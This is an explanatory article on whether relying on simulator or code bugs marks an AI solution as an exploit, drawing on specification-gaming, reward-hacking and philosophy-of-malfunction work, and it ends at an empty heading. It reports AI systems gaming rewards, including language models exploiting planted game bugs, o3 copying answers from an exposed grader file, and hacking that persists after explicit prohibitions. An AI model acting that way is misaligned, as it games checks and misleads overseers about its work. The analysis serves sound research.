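# Reliance on Simulator or Implementation Bugs as a Test for AI Exploits

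## The test and where it comes from

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to jump. Some struck two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the simulator's collision code, and the error threw them into the air. Sims repaired the code and later creatures found other ways to move, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

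Under the *bug test*, a solution is an exploit if its success depends on a bug. An *exploit* is a solution that scores well but that the people who set the task would not count as doing it. A *bug* is a defect that makes a program behave differently from its *specification*, the written or assumed statement of what the program should do. The test seems natural for Sims's jumpers, because their height came from the collision error and nobody who asks for a jumping creature has that in mind. Most of the difficulty with the test comes from solutions that depend on a bug but still do the task as intended, and from exploits that don't depend on a bug.

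### What the search has to go on

An *agent* is a program that takes actions, such as moving a robot's joints or pressing the buttons of a video game. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose the next action from what it observes. The *environment* is the program the agent acts in, including its rules, physics and scoring. Many environments are *simulators*, programs meant to imitate something else, such as the motion of physical bodies.

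A computer produces the policy, so nobody has to write it by hand. One way to do this is *evolutionary search*, which Sims used. The computer starts with a population of candidates, runs each one in the environment and scores it with a formula called the *fitness function*. It copies the high scorers with small random changes, drops the rest, and repeats this for many generations. To take an example from Lehman and colleagues, the fitness function for a walking robot might measure how far the robot gets before it falls. The search would then copy and change the controllers that travelled farthest.

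*Reinforcement learning* usually trains a single policy. The agent tries actions, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results across machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug nearer to the sink and loses some if it breaks the mug.

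Neither method can separate an intended rule from a mistake. An environment contains a transition function *T*, which computes what happens next from the present situation and the agent's action, and a reward function *R*, which scores each step. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of *R* over a whole run. The designer has in mind a different transition function, *T′*, in which a body cannot gain energy by touching itself. But *T′* exists only as an idea or, at best, a document. The computer runs *T*, and the results don't show where *T* differs from *T′*. A jump from strong legs and a jump from a collision error are both recorded as a sequence of situations with a score. If the error gives the higher score, the search moves towards the error.

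Evolution may also find an exploit quickly. Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole in the score is often simpler to evolve than the behaviour the experimenter wanted. The same is true of errors in simulated physics, since a creature that only needs to knock two corners together has less to evolve than one that needs working legs.

A person playing the same game would use common sense and some physical intuition, and would not do many of the things the program allows. Dharna and colleagues attribute much of the problem to this difference. Designers expect a roughly human approach to the task, so they leave constraints unwritten, but the agent is limited only by the constraints that somebody coded.

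### A weak and a strong reading

People can mean two things by the bug test, and the evidence bears on them differently.

On the *weak reading*, any solution that depends on a bug is an exploit, but other solutions may be exploits too. On the *strong reading*, a solution is an exploit only if it depends on a bug. Anyone who holds both readings believes that a solution is an exploit if and only if it depends on a bug.

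A researcher needs only the weak reading to reject a robot's gait because it relies on a physics error, but needs the strong reading to conclude that the robot has really learned to walk because a search of the simulator found no errors. The second inference is much riskier, since the score can measure the wrong thing even when the simulator has no errors.

Refuting the strong reading requires an exploit in an environment where the code works as its programmers intended. The usual candidate comes from OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which a boat circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing and never finished its race.

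A solution that depends on a bug, but that the people who set the task still accept, would refute the weak reading. Lehman and colleagues report a case that comes close. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. The search returned programs that seemed to have too few rules to do this. The experimenters suspected an exploit and expected that running the solution on every possible case would expose a bug in the fitness calculation, but the solution got every case right. When they read the code, they found that part of the solution's logic came from the order in which the platform's logic engine evaluated the rules.

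Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution. It would refute the weak reading only if the evaluation order was a fault rather than a property of the engine. The experimenters do not seem to have regarded it as a fault, so the case is probably not a counterexample. But this classification depends on what counts as "faulty". If the engine's documentation had promised that order would make no difference, the same program, with the same perfect record, would have depended on a bug.

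### How researchers sorted their cases

The bug test is plausible largely because of how researchers have classified their own surprising results. Lehman and colleagues asked people who work on digital evolution for anecdotes, received 90 submissions, and published 32 stories in four groups. Two of the groups contain mostly unwelcome results. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where experimenters asked for something other than what they thought. "Unintended debugging" covers cases where the search found and used previously unknown bugs, including Sims's jumpers. The other two groups contain results that went beyond what the experimenters expected or that resembled something in biology.

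Once the bug cases have their own category, it is easy to treat the bug as what makes them illegitimate. One sentence in the collection nearly does this when it contrasts the welcome surprises, which it calls "legitimate solutions", with "subverting experimenter intent or exploiting latent bugs". This is close to the weak reading, because exploiting a bug is enough by itself to make a solution illegitimate. It also counts against the strong reading, because the sentence lists subverting the experimenter's intent as a separate way for a solution to be illegitimate.

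The two categories also do not match the test exactly. One story under "unintended debugging" concerns a robot arm whose gripper the experimenters had disabled on purpose, to see how it would push a box around without grasping. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and made it close around the box. This defeated the experimenters' plan, but the story involves no programming error.

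Conversely, one story listed under "misspecified fitness functions" could also have been classed as a simulator bug, because the score and the simulated physics were the same piece of code. William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function, and the search piled all the atoms onto a single point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model had not handled that edge case.

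Dharna and colleagues, who present their 26 anecdotes as a sequel, use a similar division for what they call reward hacking, in which an agent gets reward by an effective but unintended route. Either the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well while missing the goal behind the scoring rules, or the environment is too loose, and the agent gets around the challenge even though the reward may be reasonable. Loose environments include those with omissions and unforeseen interactions as well as glitches, so this category is much wider than faulty code. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify the task. They sometimes classify an anecdote by which part the researchers chose to repair.

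The blog post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* draws a firmer line. Goodhart's Law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The post separates the design specification, a high-level description of what the system should execute, from the implementation specification, the code that actually runs. A bug is a mismatch between the two, which suits the bug test well because someone could in principle compare them. The looping boat's problem arises a step earlier, because the design itself is a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted.

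Engineering practice makes use of the same distinction. The troubleshooting table in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs in separate rows. For reward hacking, the engineer looks for a loophole in the reward. The sign of a simulator bug is a policy that discovers impossible behaviour, and the engineer tries to reproduce it with a scripted policy, which follows fixed instructions instead of learning.

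### Why faulty code is an attractive criterion

Much of the test's appeal is that a programmer can check the result. They can point to the faulty line, show what triggers it, fix it, and rerun the same policy to see whether the score falls. People who disagree about whether a simulated creature "really" jumped can still agree on whether the collision code has a bug.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by turning the red block upside down. *Specification gaming* places this solution at the undesirable end of a spectrum of novel solutions and Move 37 at the desirable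 end. AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, and the move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected and came from systems pursuing the objectives they had. The paper says of solutions along this spectrum that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

The bug test seems to supply the missing distinction for at least part of the spectrum. It separates Move 37 from Sims's jumping creatures, because AlphaGo needed no error in its Go program to play the move, whereas the creatures could not have reached their height without an error in their simulator. It does not separate Move 37 from the flipped Lego block, which is the comparison Krakovna and colleagues draw. The flip needed no error either, since the arm did raise the bottom face and the reward was calculated as written.

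They have another reason to doubt that the bug is what matters. They treat the exploitation of simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming, and their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They think the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, in which the designer made a wrong assumption about how the simulated physics worked and built the task on it. The same thing could happen outside a simulator. A system that manages road traffic might find a security hole in the routing software that its designers had never thought to rule out. If this view is right, faulty code is one place where wrong assumptions show up, and there is no reason to expect it to be the only one. This counts against the strong reading but not the weak one.

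Researchers have also looked for a checkable criterion in work on language models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reward hacking without relying on human judges or other models. They planted opportunities for it in text-based games and wrote code that flags each use. In five of the games, the opportunity was a bug in the game's source code, which the model could find and read in a mock file system. They describe the offence as "exploiting an implementation flaw rather than playing within the rules", which is almost word for word the weak reading. Across twelve models, an average of 34.8% of runs included at least one use of a planted bug, with each run consisting of three games in a row. The rate ranged from 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus.

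Unlike Sims's creatures, these models were trained on a great deal of text about games and rules, and a prompt can tell them in plain words what the designer wants, including things the score leaves out. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues gave five models access to both a planted bug and a hidden file containing the answer. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate of hacking for every model but did not bring it to zero.

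Roth and colleagues do not adopt the strong reading, since they also flag a model for opening the answer file or reading an opponent's private instructions, neither of which requires an error in the game's code. Their detector can be exact because the designers decided beforehand what would count as a hack, which Sims had not done when his creatures left the ground. For the planted bugs, the designers had also written both the correct rule and the departure from it, so nobody had to ask whether the code was faulty.

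## What makes code faulty

Unlike Roth and colleagues, most people who build an environment have not written out the correct rules to compare with their code. They have to judge the code against something else, and in many hard cases what they choose determines whether the code counts as faulty.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out engineers' vocabulary for defects. A system's *function* is what people intend it to do. A *failure* is an event in which the behaviour users receive departs from that function. An *error* is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and "bug" is an everyday word for it.

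For Sims's jumping creatures, the fault was the mistake in the collision code. It lay dormant until two corners of a body struck together in the right way. The collision left an error in the simulator's memory, presumably a speed that no real body could have gained, and the failure came when the simulator showed a creature flying into the air. A fault can lie dormant for years if no input activates it. Evolutionary search supplies many odd inputs, so it can activate faults that a human tester would never reach.

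A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from the function. Without a function, none of the three terms applies. Someone who knew every line of Sims's simulator but not its purpose could predict each jump and still have no reason to call any of them a failure.

People normally describe a system's function in a specification, but they can describe it badly, so Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the function itself. If a program follows its specification exactly and its users find the result unacceptable, the specification contains the fault. This makes sense for an air traffic control system, where a collision is a failure even if the software met its specification. But this approach requires judgement, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They also count as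 faults some decisions that developers made deliberately, often to save money or keep a program fast, and recognised as wrong only after a failure.

In the narrow sense, a bug is a place where the code departs from what its programmers planned. The wide sense covers anything in the code or the plan that keeps the program from doing what people want it to do.

If the scoring code worked as planned, OpenAI's looping boat used no bug in the narrow sense, and it refutes the strong reading of the bug test. In the wide sense the plan itself was faulty, so the boat did use a bug and is no longer a counterexample. But the wide sense also makes the strong reading uninformative. If "bug" covers whatever lets a solution score high without doing what people wanted, finding the bug requires already knowing that the solution is an exploit, so nobody can identify exploits by looking for bugs first.

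### The specification as a norm

A mismatch between two things doesn't by itself show which one should be corrected. A forecast that doesn't match the weather is wrong, but when a house doesn't match its blueprint, the mistake is usually in the house.

Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, builds on this difference in *Computational Intention*. Whether a specification and a program agree is a matter of logic, he argues, but the "direction of governance", meaning which one is the standard for the other, depends on intention. A program is incorrect when it disagrees with a text that people have chosen as its standard. If people used the same text only to describe the program, a mismatch would be a mistake in the text.

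Turner also holds that programs must have purposes. Rapaport (2019) disagrees in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, arguing that a program need not have one. This looks right for at least some programs, since anyone can run a random string of valid instructions. But it does little to weaken the account of correctness, because a program without a purpose would also have no bugs, and nobody would apply the bug test to it. People build training environments for a purpose, so the practical problem with them is that the governing text is often missing or vague.

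### Whether software can malfunction

A cracked windscreen wiper malfunctions because it cleans worse than other wipers of its model. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) say that an artefact *dysfunctions* in this way when it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of artefacts of its type. They argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because all copies share one design, so a copy that performs worse than the rest must be running on bad hardware.

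Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but types a plus sign. Every copy of the code will add correctly. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy against addition, the function the code now has, and attribute the mistake to the programmer.

They also consider a milder problem, which they call *misfunction*, in which an artefact does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their example is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. They argue that single copies of a program cannot misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare them with. A whole program can misfunction in a loose sense, if another program for the same job lacks the side effect. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever the user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. When a referee asked about a world with no other word processor, they replied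 that the comparison needs only a possible program that meets the same requirements without restarting.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) make the best objection to the argument, which they say assumes that software is a self-contained unit and that it gives the engineer complete control over what the machine does. Neither assumption fits current practice. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many people's work comes between the source code and the running program. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and no designer has made an error. On their website, Understanding Software (2025), they add that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed and why.

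A simulator may do something its users never wanted even though no single line of code is faulty. For example, a simulated body might gain energy because a physics library and a compiler treat rounding differently, each in keeping with its own documentation. Such cases are a good objection to blaming every failure on a designer. They are also a problem for the bug test, because there may be no specific bug to identify.

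Despite the objection, code still has to be judged against something outside itself. The program with the stray plus sign is faulty only because somebody meant it to multiply. Dewhurst (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*. He argues that hardware problems and programming errors both exist, but that neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction.

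### What a machine's behaviour leaves open

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in lectures in 1984 that an observer cannot work out a program's intended function from its behaviour alone, however long they watch. He left most of this material unpublished, and Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are something like the states of a program running on the brain, but his argument also applies to ordinary machines.

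*Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) uses the example of an operation that Kripke called "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, *x* quus *y* is their ordinary sum. Otherwise it is 5. Suppose a machine has only handled numbers below 57, so its outputs fit addition and quus equally well. If someone then enters 68 and 57 and the machine prints 5, either it was adding and has broken down, or it was computing quus and is working correctly.

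Kripke argues that a machine can be called malfunctioning only as an implementation of a particular program, a point Burgess calls the most crucial in the whole discussion. We therefore can't show that the machine was adding by saying it would have printed 125 if nothing had gone wrong, because "gone wrong" already assumes a program. The physical facts may determine whether the machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of addition, and whether it is malfunctioning as an implementation of quus, but they don't determine which program to judge it by.

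Several readers objected in the comments on Feser's post that anyone who understands a machine's circuits can see which operation it will perform, even on numbers it has never processed. They are right that the circuits allow this prediction. Other readers replied with the example of a pocket calculator that displays "Error" when a total gets too large. It may be failing to add, or it may be correctly performing an operation that returns "Error" above a certain size. The wiring shows exactly where the limit is, but not whether the limit is a defect. One reader gave the example of a fuse, which can look like a faulty part to someone who doesn't know that it was designed to break.

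Burgess raises another objection, drawn from the work of the philosopher David Lewis. Perhaps some functions are more natural than others, and a machine computes the most natural one that fits its behaviour. Kripke considered a version based on simplicity but complained that nobody had worked out the right measure of it. Programmers still rely on something like simplicity. If gravity stops at one spot on a simulated plain, they assume a mistake, because that would be a strange thing to plan. This is a sensible guess for a simulator but much less safe for a game, whose designers put in strange exceptions on purpose.

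Kripke's argument still allows for bugs, because he grants that people designed computers with definite intentions. Identifying a bug therefore requires finding out what people meant the code to do, and studying an environment's behaviour, or even its code, is not enough. Jeff Buechner (2018) extends the argument to computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* He asks which user gets to stipulate the function, the same kind of question that arises in disputes over who may declare a bug, and leaves it open.

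### Intended machines and weird states

Computer security has a more formal version of the same idea. Thomas Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), argues that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have been. He calls that version the *intended finite-state machine*, which has a finite set of states and rules for which state follows each input and what the machine outputs. The real program is an attempt to imitate this machine on a general-purpose computer.

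The computer has far more possible states than the intended machine. Some represent an intended state, and others are temporary steps between intended states. The rest are *weird states*, which have no meaning in the design.

In a small game, for example, a courier can pick up a parcel and drop it at its destination, and the designer wants each round to yield at most one point. The program uses two flags to record whether the courier is holding the parcel and whether a delivery has taken place.

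| Intended state | Holding | Delivered | After "pick up" | After "drop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | Carrying | Empty |
| Carrying | 1 | 0 | Carrying | Done, and one point |
| Done | 0 | 1 | Done | Done |

The holding and delivered flags have four possible combinations, and the design uses only three. Suppose the programmer forgets to make "pick up" check whether the round is over, so it always sets the holding flag to 1. The code for "drop" checks only the holding flag. If that flag is 1, "drop" awards a point, sets the delivered flag to 1 and then clears the holding flag.

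This works as planned in the Empty and Carrying states, but in Done, "pick up" produces the combination (1, 1), which isn't in the table. "Drop" then awards another point and returns the game to Done. A policy that alternates the two actions collects a point every two steps until the round ends.

The combination (1, 1) also occurs briefly in every ordinary delivery, after the code sets one flag and before it clears the other. Dullien would class that as a passing step, because the program reaches Done whatever the player does next. His definition of a state includes the program's current line as well as the contents of memory.

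He uses the term *weird machine* for the device that results when code written for intended states runs on weird ones. He defines *exploitation* as getting a program into a weird state and then choosing inputs that make it violate a *security property*. A security property is a statement in the specification about how the machine must behave. For the courier, the corresponding property would be that no round yields more than one point.

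This is narrower than the sense of "exploit" in the bug test, since the looping boat needed no weird state. It also requires the solution to break something people care about, which the weak reading does not. Suppose the program used the holding flag only to draw the parcel in the courier's hand. Picking up after a delivery would still produce a weird state but no extra points, and Dullien would not call that exploitation unless the program broke a security property.

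The implementation also affects how much an attacker can do from a weird state. Dullien wrote two programs that implement the same intended machine, a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one only when given its password. He imagined an attacker who can change a single bit of memory. This attacker could obtain somebody else's secret from the version that used linked lists, but Dullien proved that the attacker gained no significant advantage against the version that used a plain array.

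Not every bug produces a weird state. If the code for "drop" did not check the holding flag, the game could go straight from Empty to Done and award an unearned point. Both states are intended, but the transition between them is wrong. A bug test built on the intended machine would therefore have to check transitions and outputs as well as states.

If the designer had wanted the courier to go back for more parcels, the combination (1, 1) would mean "carrying again after an earlier delivery", the intended machine would have four states, and the same code would contain no fault. A run that scores ten points would then be good play. Dullien's account is exact once somebody supplies the intended machine, but he notes that programmers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or does not exist.

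### Four kinds of defect

People who report that an agent "found a bug" may mean any of four situations, which the narrow and wide senses classify differently.

| Defect | Example | Bug in the narrow sense? | Bug in the wide sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in the code | A plus sign where the programmer meant to multiply | Yes | Yes |
| A numerical approximation that breaks down | A formula for motion that gains energy at high speed | Depends on what the plan promised | Yes |
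| A real-world constraint left out | A simulated motor with no limit on its strength | No, unless the plan included the limit | Yes |
| A rule coded as planned but badly chosen | A reward for the height of a block's bottom face | No | Yes |

Approximations are hard to classify as correct or faulty because programmers can have more than one plan for a simulator. The equations of motion describe change at every instant, but a computer can only advance in steps, so programmers use a method such as Euler integration that is nearly right when the steps are small. Even if they code the method without mistakes, bodies may speed up for no physical reason. The code is correct if the plan was to use that method with that step size, but faulty if the plan was for bodies to conserve energy. Most programmers probably had both plans in mind and didn't expect to have to choose between them. Avižienis and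 colleagues have a category that fits many of these cases, the deliberate fault that results from a trade-off to preserve acceptable performance.

Unlike a slip, a left-out constraint leaves no wrong line to find. Floridi and colleagues describe a gas range that scorched the floor beneath it because the makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield. Punch's piled-up carbon atoms may be another example. If the specification also left out the constraint, Avižienis and colleagues would call the gap an omission fault in the specification.

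Researchers do not always keep to one sense. Someone who calls a motor without a strength limit a bug, but not a badly chosen reward, is using the wide sense for the physics and the narrow sense for the score. This is partly justified, because a real motor has a limit whether or not anybody wrote it down. The physics therefore has a standard independent of what the programmers intended, which the score usually lacks.

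### Simulators and games

A simulator can be wrong about the world. Its users can check the code against the equations and the equations against measurements, and a mismatch in either check gives them a specific fault to point to. They may disagree about how much accuracy they need, but a simulated robot that gains energy by knocking its legs together is clearly doing something no physical robot could do.

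Unlike a simulator, most games have no original to copy. A character who jumps four times his own height breaks no law of the game's world, because the programmers made that world. One could even argue that the code is the rules, so nothing the code permits could break them and a game could not contain a bug.

A game can have faulty code even if its code defines its rules, because a game is also a product with a function. In 2008 the makers of the online game *EVE Online* released a patch that used the name of a file Windows needs to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues cite the case as a design error in the software, and it was an error regardless of how the game's rules are defined.

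Oddities that stay inside the game are the difficult case. A game is more than a process in a computer. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker, 2009) lists a baseball game among the things that depend on intentions. A dance step, unlike a bodily motion, could not occur in a world without beings who have beliefs and wishes. Similarly, a number can change in memory without anybody's help, but it counts as a point only because people treat it as one. The code carries out the rules of a game, but people's attitudes make them rules, and those attitudes can differ from the code.

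When an old game runs on a modern computer, a fault can lie in the game or in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console. The emulator should match the console. If a strange event also happens on the console, the emulator is right to reproduce it, and any fault lies in the game. Judging the glitch in the Atari game *Q\*bert* still requires knowing what the game itself should match.

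There are four obvious standards for judging whether code is faulty, and the courier game helps compare them. One is the game's manual, which might contain the sentence "Score a point by delivering the parcel". That sentence is true of both the three-state and the four-state design, so it does not settle which is correct. Manuals are for people learning to play, and they seldom cover what happens when somebody tries to pick up a parcel after the round is over.

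Design notes are better evidence, because they come closest to the governing text in Turner's account. A note that reads "one parcel per round" would make the second point a fault. But a designer may never have written such a note, or may have changed her mind since.

An earlier version of the game, in which the score always stopped at one, would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake or a new feature. Floridi and colleagues point out that a later version may alter the design so much that the two no longer implement the same algorithm, in which case the older version can't be used to judge whether the newer one is faulty.

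Players bring expectations from other games. If every other courier game lets them go back for more parcels, they will see the extra points as part of ordinary play. They would be surprised to hear that, according to the designer's notes, their best score depends on a bug.

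## What it means for a solution to depend on a bug

Suppose the designer of the courier game did write "one parcel per round", so the missing check in "pick up" is a fault. In a round of 20 steps, a policy that alternates "pick up" and "drop" scores 10 points. If the programmer adds the check, the same policy scores 1. Another policy, which delivers the parcel and then does nothing, scores 1 with or without the check, so only the alternating policy's score depends on the fault.

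This comparison works for any environment. Let *J*(*p*, *E*) be the average score of policy *p* in environment *E* over many runs, and let *E′* be *E* with the fault repaired and everything else unchanged. The *bug dependence* of *p* is

*J*(*p*, *E*) − *J*(*p*, *E′*)

It is 9 for the alternating policy and 0 for the other. A negative value would mean the fault lowered the policy's score.

### Triggering, profiting and needing

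A program can run faulty code and still produce the right output, which software testers call coincidental correctness. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that a fault shows only if it makes the program's state incorrect and that incorrect state then affects the output.

In the courier game, every delivery reaches the faulty code, because every "pick up" runs the line that lacks the check. The state becomes incorrect only if the courier picks up a parcel after the round's delivery, and the score changes only if the courier then drops it. A policy that delivers, picks up again and waits *triggers* the fault without *profiting* from it. The alternating policy triggers the fault, profits from it and also *needs* it, since no policy can score more than 1 in the repaired game.

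An agent can exploit a flaw even when it could complete the task without it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight tool calls. The model found a grader file that already listed the identifiers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent did the task honestly.

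Thaman tested 13 models and then closed many such loopholes. The share of runs containing an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the loopholes were exposed files and lax checks, so the result is only indirect evidence about coding errors. Some exploits also never led to a success, because the grader recomputed the answers on hidden data. Still, if many successes had needed an exploit, the success rate should have fallen further.

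Some benchmarks now record whether an agent used an exploit separately from whether it was rewarded. *Incident-Arena* (2026) counts a "successful exploit" only when an agent both exploits the task and receives the reward. This distinguishes rewarded exploits from unrewarded ones, but it does not measure whether the agent needed the exploit to get the reward. The o3 run would count as a successful exploit even though the agent could have earned the reward honestly.

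### A second route to the same score

If we treat the exposed file as the bug, the o3 agent's solution in that task barely depended on it. The agent used the file, but switched to another way of getting the answer when the file was gone.

Philosophers call this problem preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins. One shoots a dictator, and the other, who was ready to fire, holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. Her shot caused the death, yet the dictator would have died without it. David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Once her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already given up his chance, so the death depends on that bullet.

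An experimenter can do something similar by recording the agent's actions and replaying them in *E′*. The recording can't switch to a backup plan, so an attempt to copy a missing file produces nothing. Replay works well in a game where the same actions always have the same results, but less well in a physics simulator, where small differences build up and recorded motor commands may fail after almost any change.

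The second route may itself be a bug. If either of two bugs gives the same advantage, repairing only one doesn't change the score, so each looks harmless when tested alone. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2019) describes two checks for systems with several components. The first is whether correcting a chosen group of components would be enough to prevent the failure, and the second is whether that group's faults would be enough to cause it if all the other components worked. For a suspected exploit, this means repairing the bugs together as well as separately.

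### Choosing the repair

The formula assumes one repaired environment, but programmers can often repair a fault in several ways. In an invented example, a simulated car drives around a walled track and scores points for distance. A coding error makes the car leave a wall slightly faster than it hit it. The specification requires only that a wall never speed a car up. A trained policy takes the corners by bouncing off the outer wall.

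| Version of the track | What happens at a wall | Average score | Bug dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | The car speeds up | 100 | |
| Repair A | The car stops | 20 | 80 |
| Repair B | The car bounces off at the speed it arrived | 95 | 5 |

Both repairs satisfy the specification. Under repair A, four fifths of the policy's score comes from the bug, so the policy counts as an exploit on the weak reading of the bug test. Under repair B, the policy's driving is unusual but legitimate, and the bug adds only a small bonus to its score. Whether the policy is an exploit therefore depends on whether the designers wanted walls to stop cars or bounce them back.

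Having more than one possible repair is not always a problem. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) defines a fault as a part of a program that could be replaced to make the program more correct. One example is a program that should add up items 1 to *N* of a list but adds items 0 to *N* − 1. A programmer can shift the range of the loop, or keep the range and read the next item at each step. Either change fixes the program, but making both introduces an error again. The two repaired programs always give the same total, so whether a policy depends on the bug would not change with the choice of repair.

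The difficulty arises when repairs behave differently in situations the policy reaches. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, imagines a bug that appears when a variable equals 2. One fix applies only at 2, the other at 2 and below, and both pass every test. The narrow fix changes less of the program's behaviour, while the wide one avoids making 2 a strange exception. Monperrus reports that his research group could not agree on which was better, and he thinks the question may have no answer. This matters for the bug test because an optimiser often reaches the untested situations where such fixes differ.

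One option is always to choose the repair that changes least. Lewis's account of "what would have happened" similarly considers the possible worlds most like the actual one. For the car, this favours repair B, which removes only the extra speed. But repair B keeps the bounce, which was also a mistake if the designers wanted walls that stop cars.

When the intention is unclear, reporting bug dependence as a range, here from 5 to 80, is more honest than giving a single figure. If all reasonable repairs give roughly the same figure, the choice between them doesn't matter.

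### Small benefits and widespread faults

Even if repair B is correct, the car still gained 5 points from the bug. Whether it needed those points to succeed depends on what counts as success. It would qualify for a race without the bug if the cutoff were 90 points, but not if the cutoff were 98, even though the bug supplied only a twentieth of its score.

A small difference may also be noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, 100 runs in each version give a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference, so a measured gain of 5 points is weak evidence of any benefit. With 1,000 runs in each version, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, and the same gain would be convincing.

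The average can also hide how the policy uses the fault. A policy that gains 5 points from the fault in every run has the same bug dependence as one that gains 500 points in one run out of a hundred. Estimating how much of a *Q\*bert* score came from a glitch therefore also requires looking at the individual runs.

Some faults affect everybody. If a simulator's gravity is 2% too weak, every creature in it jumps a little higher, including those with an ordinary jump. All their scores depend on a bug, and the weak reading would call every one of them an exploit. A sensible correction is to measure the bug dependence of an ordinary policy *q* as well and subtract it:

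[*J*(*p*, *E*) − *J*(*p*, *E′*)] − [*J*(*q*, *E*) − *J*(*q*, *E′*)]

This leaves the benefit that *p* gets beyond that of ordinary play, but it requires someone to decide what counts as ordinary play.

### Testing the old policy or training a new one

After repairing an environment, researchers often train a new policy in it instead of testing the old one. The new policy's score doesn't show how much the old policy depended on the bug. Suppose a car policy scored 100 points before repair A and scores 20 on the repaired track. A new policy trained after the repair learns to brake before corners and averages 90 points. The old policy lost 80 points after the repair, even though the new policy scores only 10 points below the old policy's original score.

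If *p′* is the new policy, the two results fit together as follows:

*J*(*p*, *E*) − *J*(*p*, *E′*) = [*J*(*p*, *E*) − *J*(*p′*, *E′*)] + [*J*(*p′*, *E′*) − *J*(*p*, *E′*)]

Here 80 = 10 + 70. The 10 points are the difference between the old score and the score a policy can learn to reach without the bug. The 70 points measure how badly the old policy suits the repaired track. If *p′* is the best possible policy there, the 70 points are what *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the optimality gap. In practice, training may not find the best policy, so the true gap could be larger.

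The bug test applies to a particular solution, so the relevant figure is 80. Retraining shows whether the task allows a similar score without that bug, but not whether the old policy depended on it. The new policy may also have found a different bug. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that won by carrying a wall across an endless plain. After the researchers enclosed the plain, later players learned to ride on boxes and to push ramps out through the walls.

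Testing the old policy in *E′* also has a weakness, since the policy may fail there only because *E′* is unfamiliar. Muratore and colleagues prove a related result for simulators whose settings, such as masses and friction, are only estimates. Even if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the best score an optimiser finds on a sample of simulated worlds will on average be at least as high as the best average score any policy could get across all such worlds. The optimiser tends to select policies that happen to suit the errors in its sample. On a real robot, such a policy may fail or damage the machine.

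Some of the drop after a repair may therefore come from overfitting to details that nobody would call a bug. An experimenter can check by making a harmless change of similar size, such as slightly altering the friction of the track. If the car's score also falls to 20 after that change, the policy is fragile, and the drop after repair A is only weak evidence that the policy depended on the bug.

### Bugs planted on purpose

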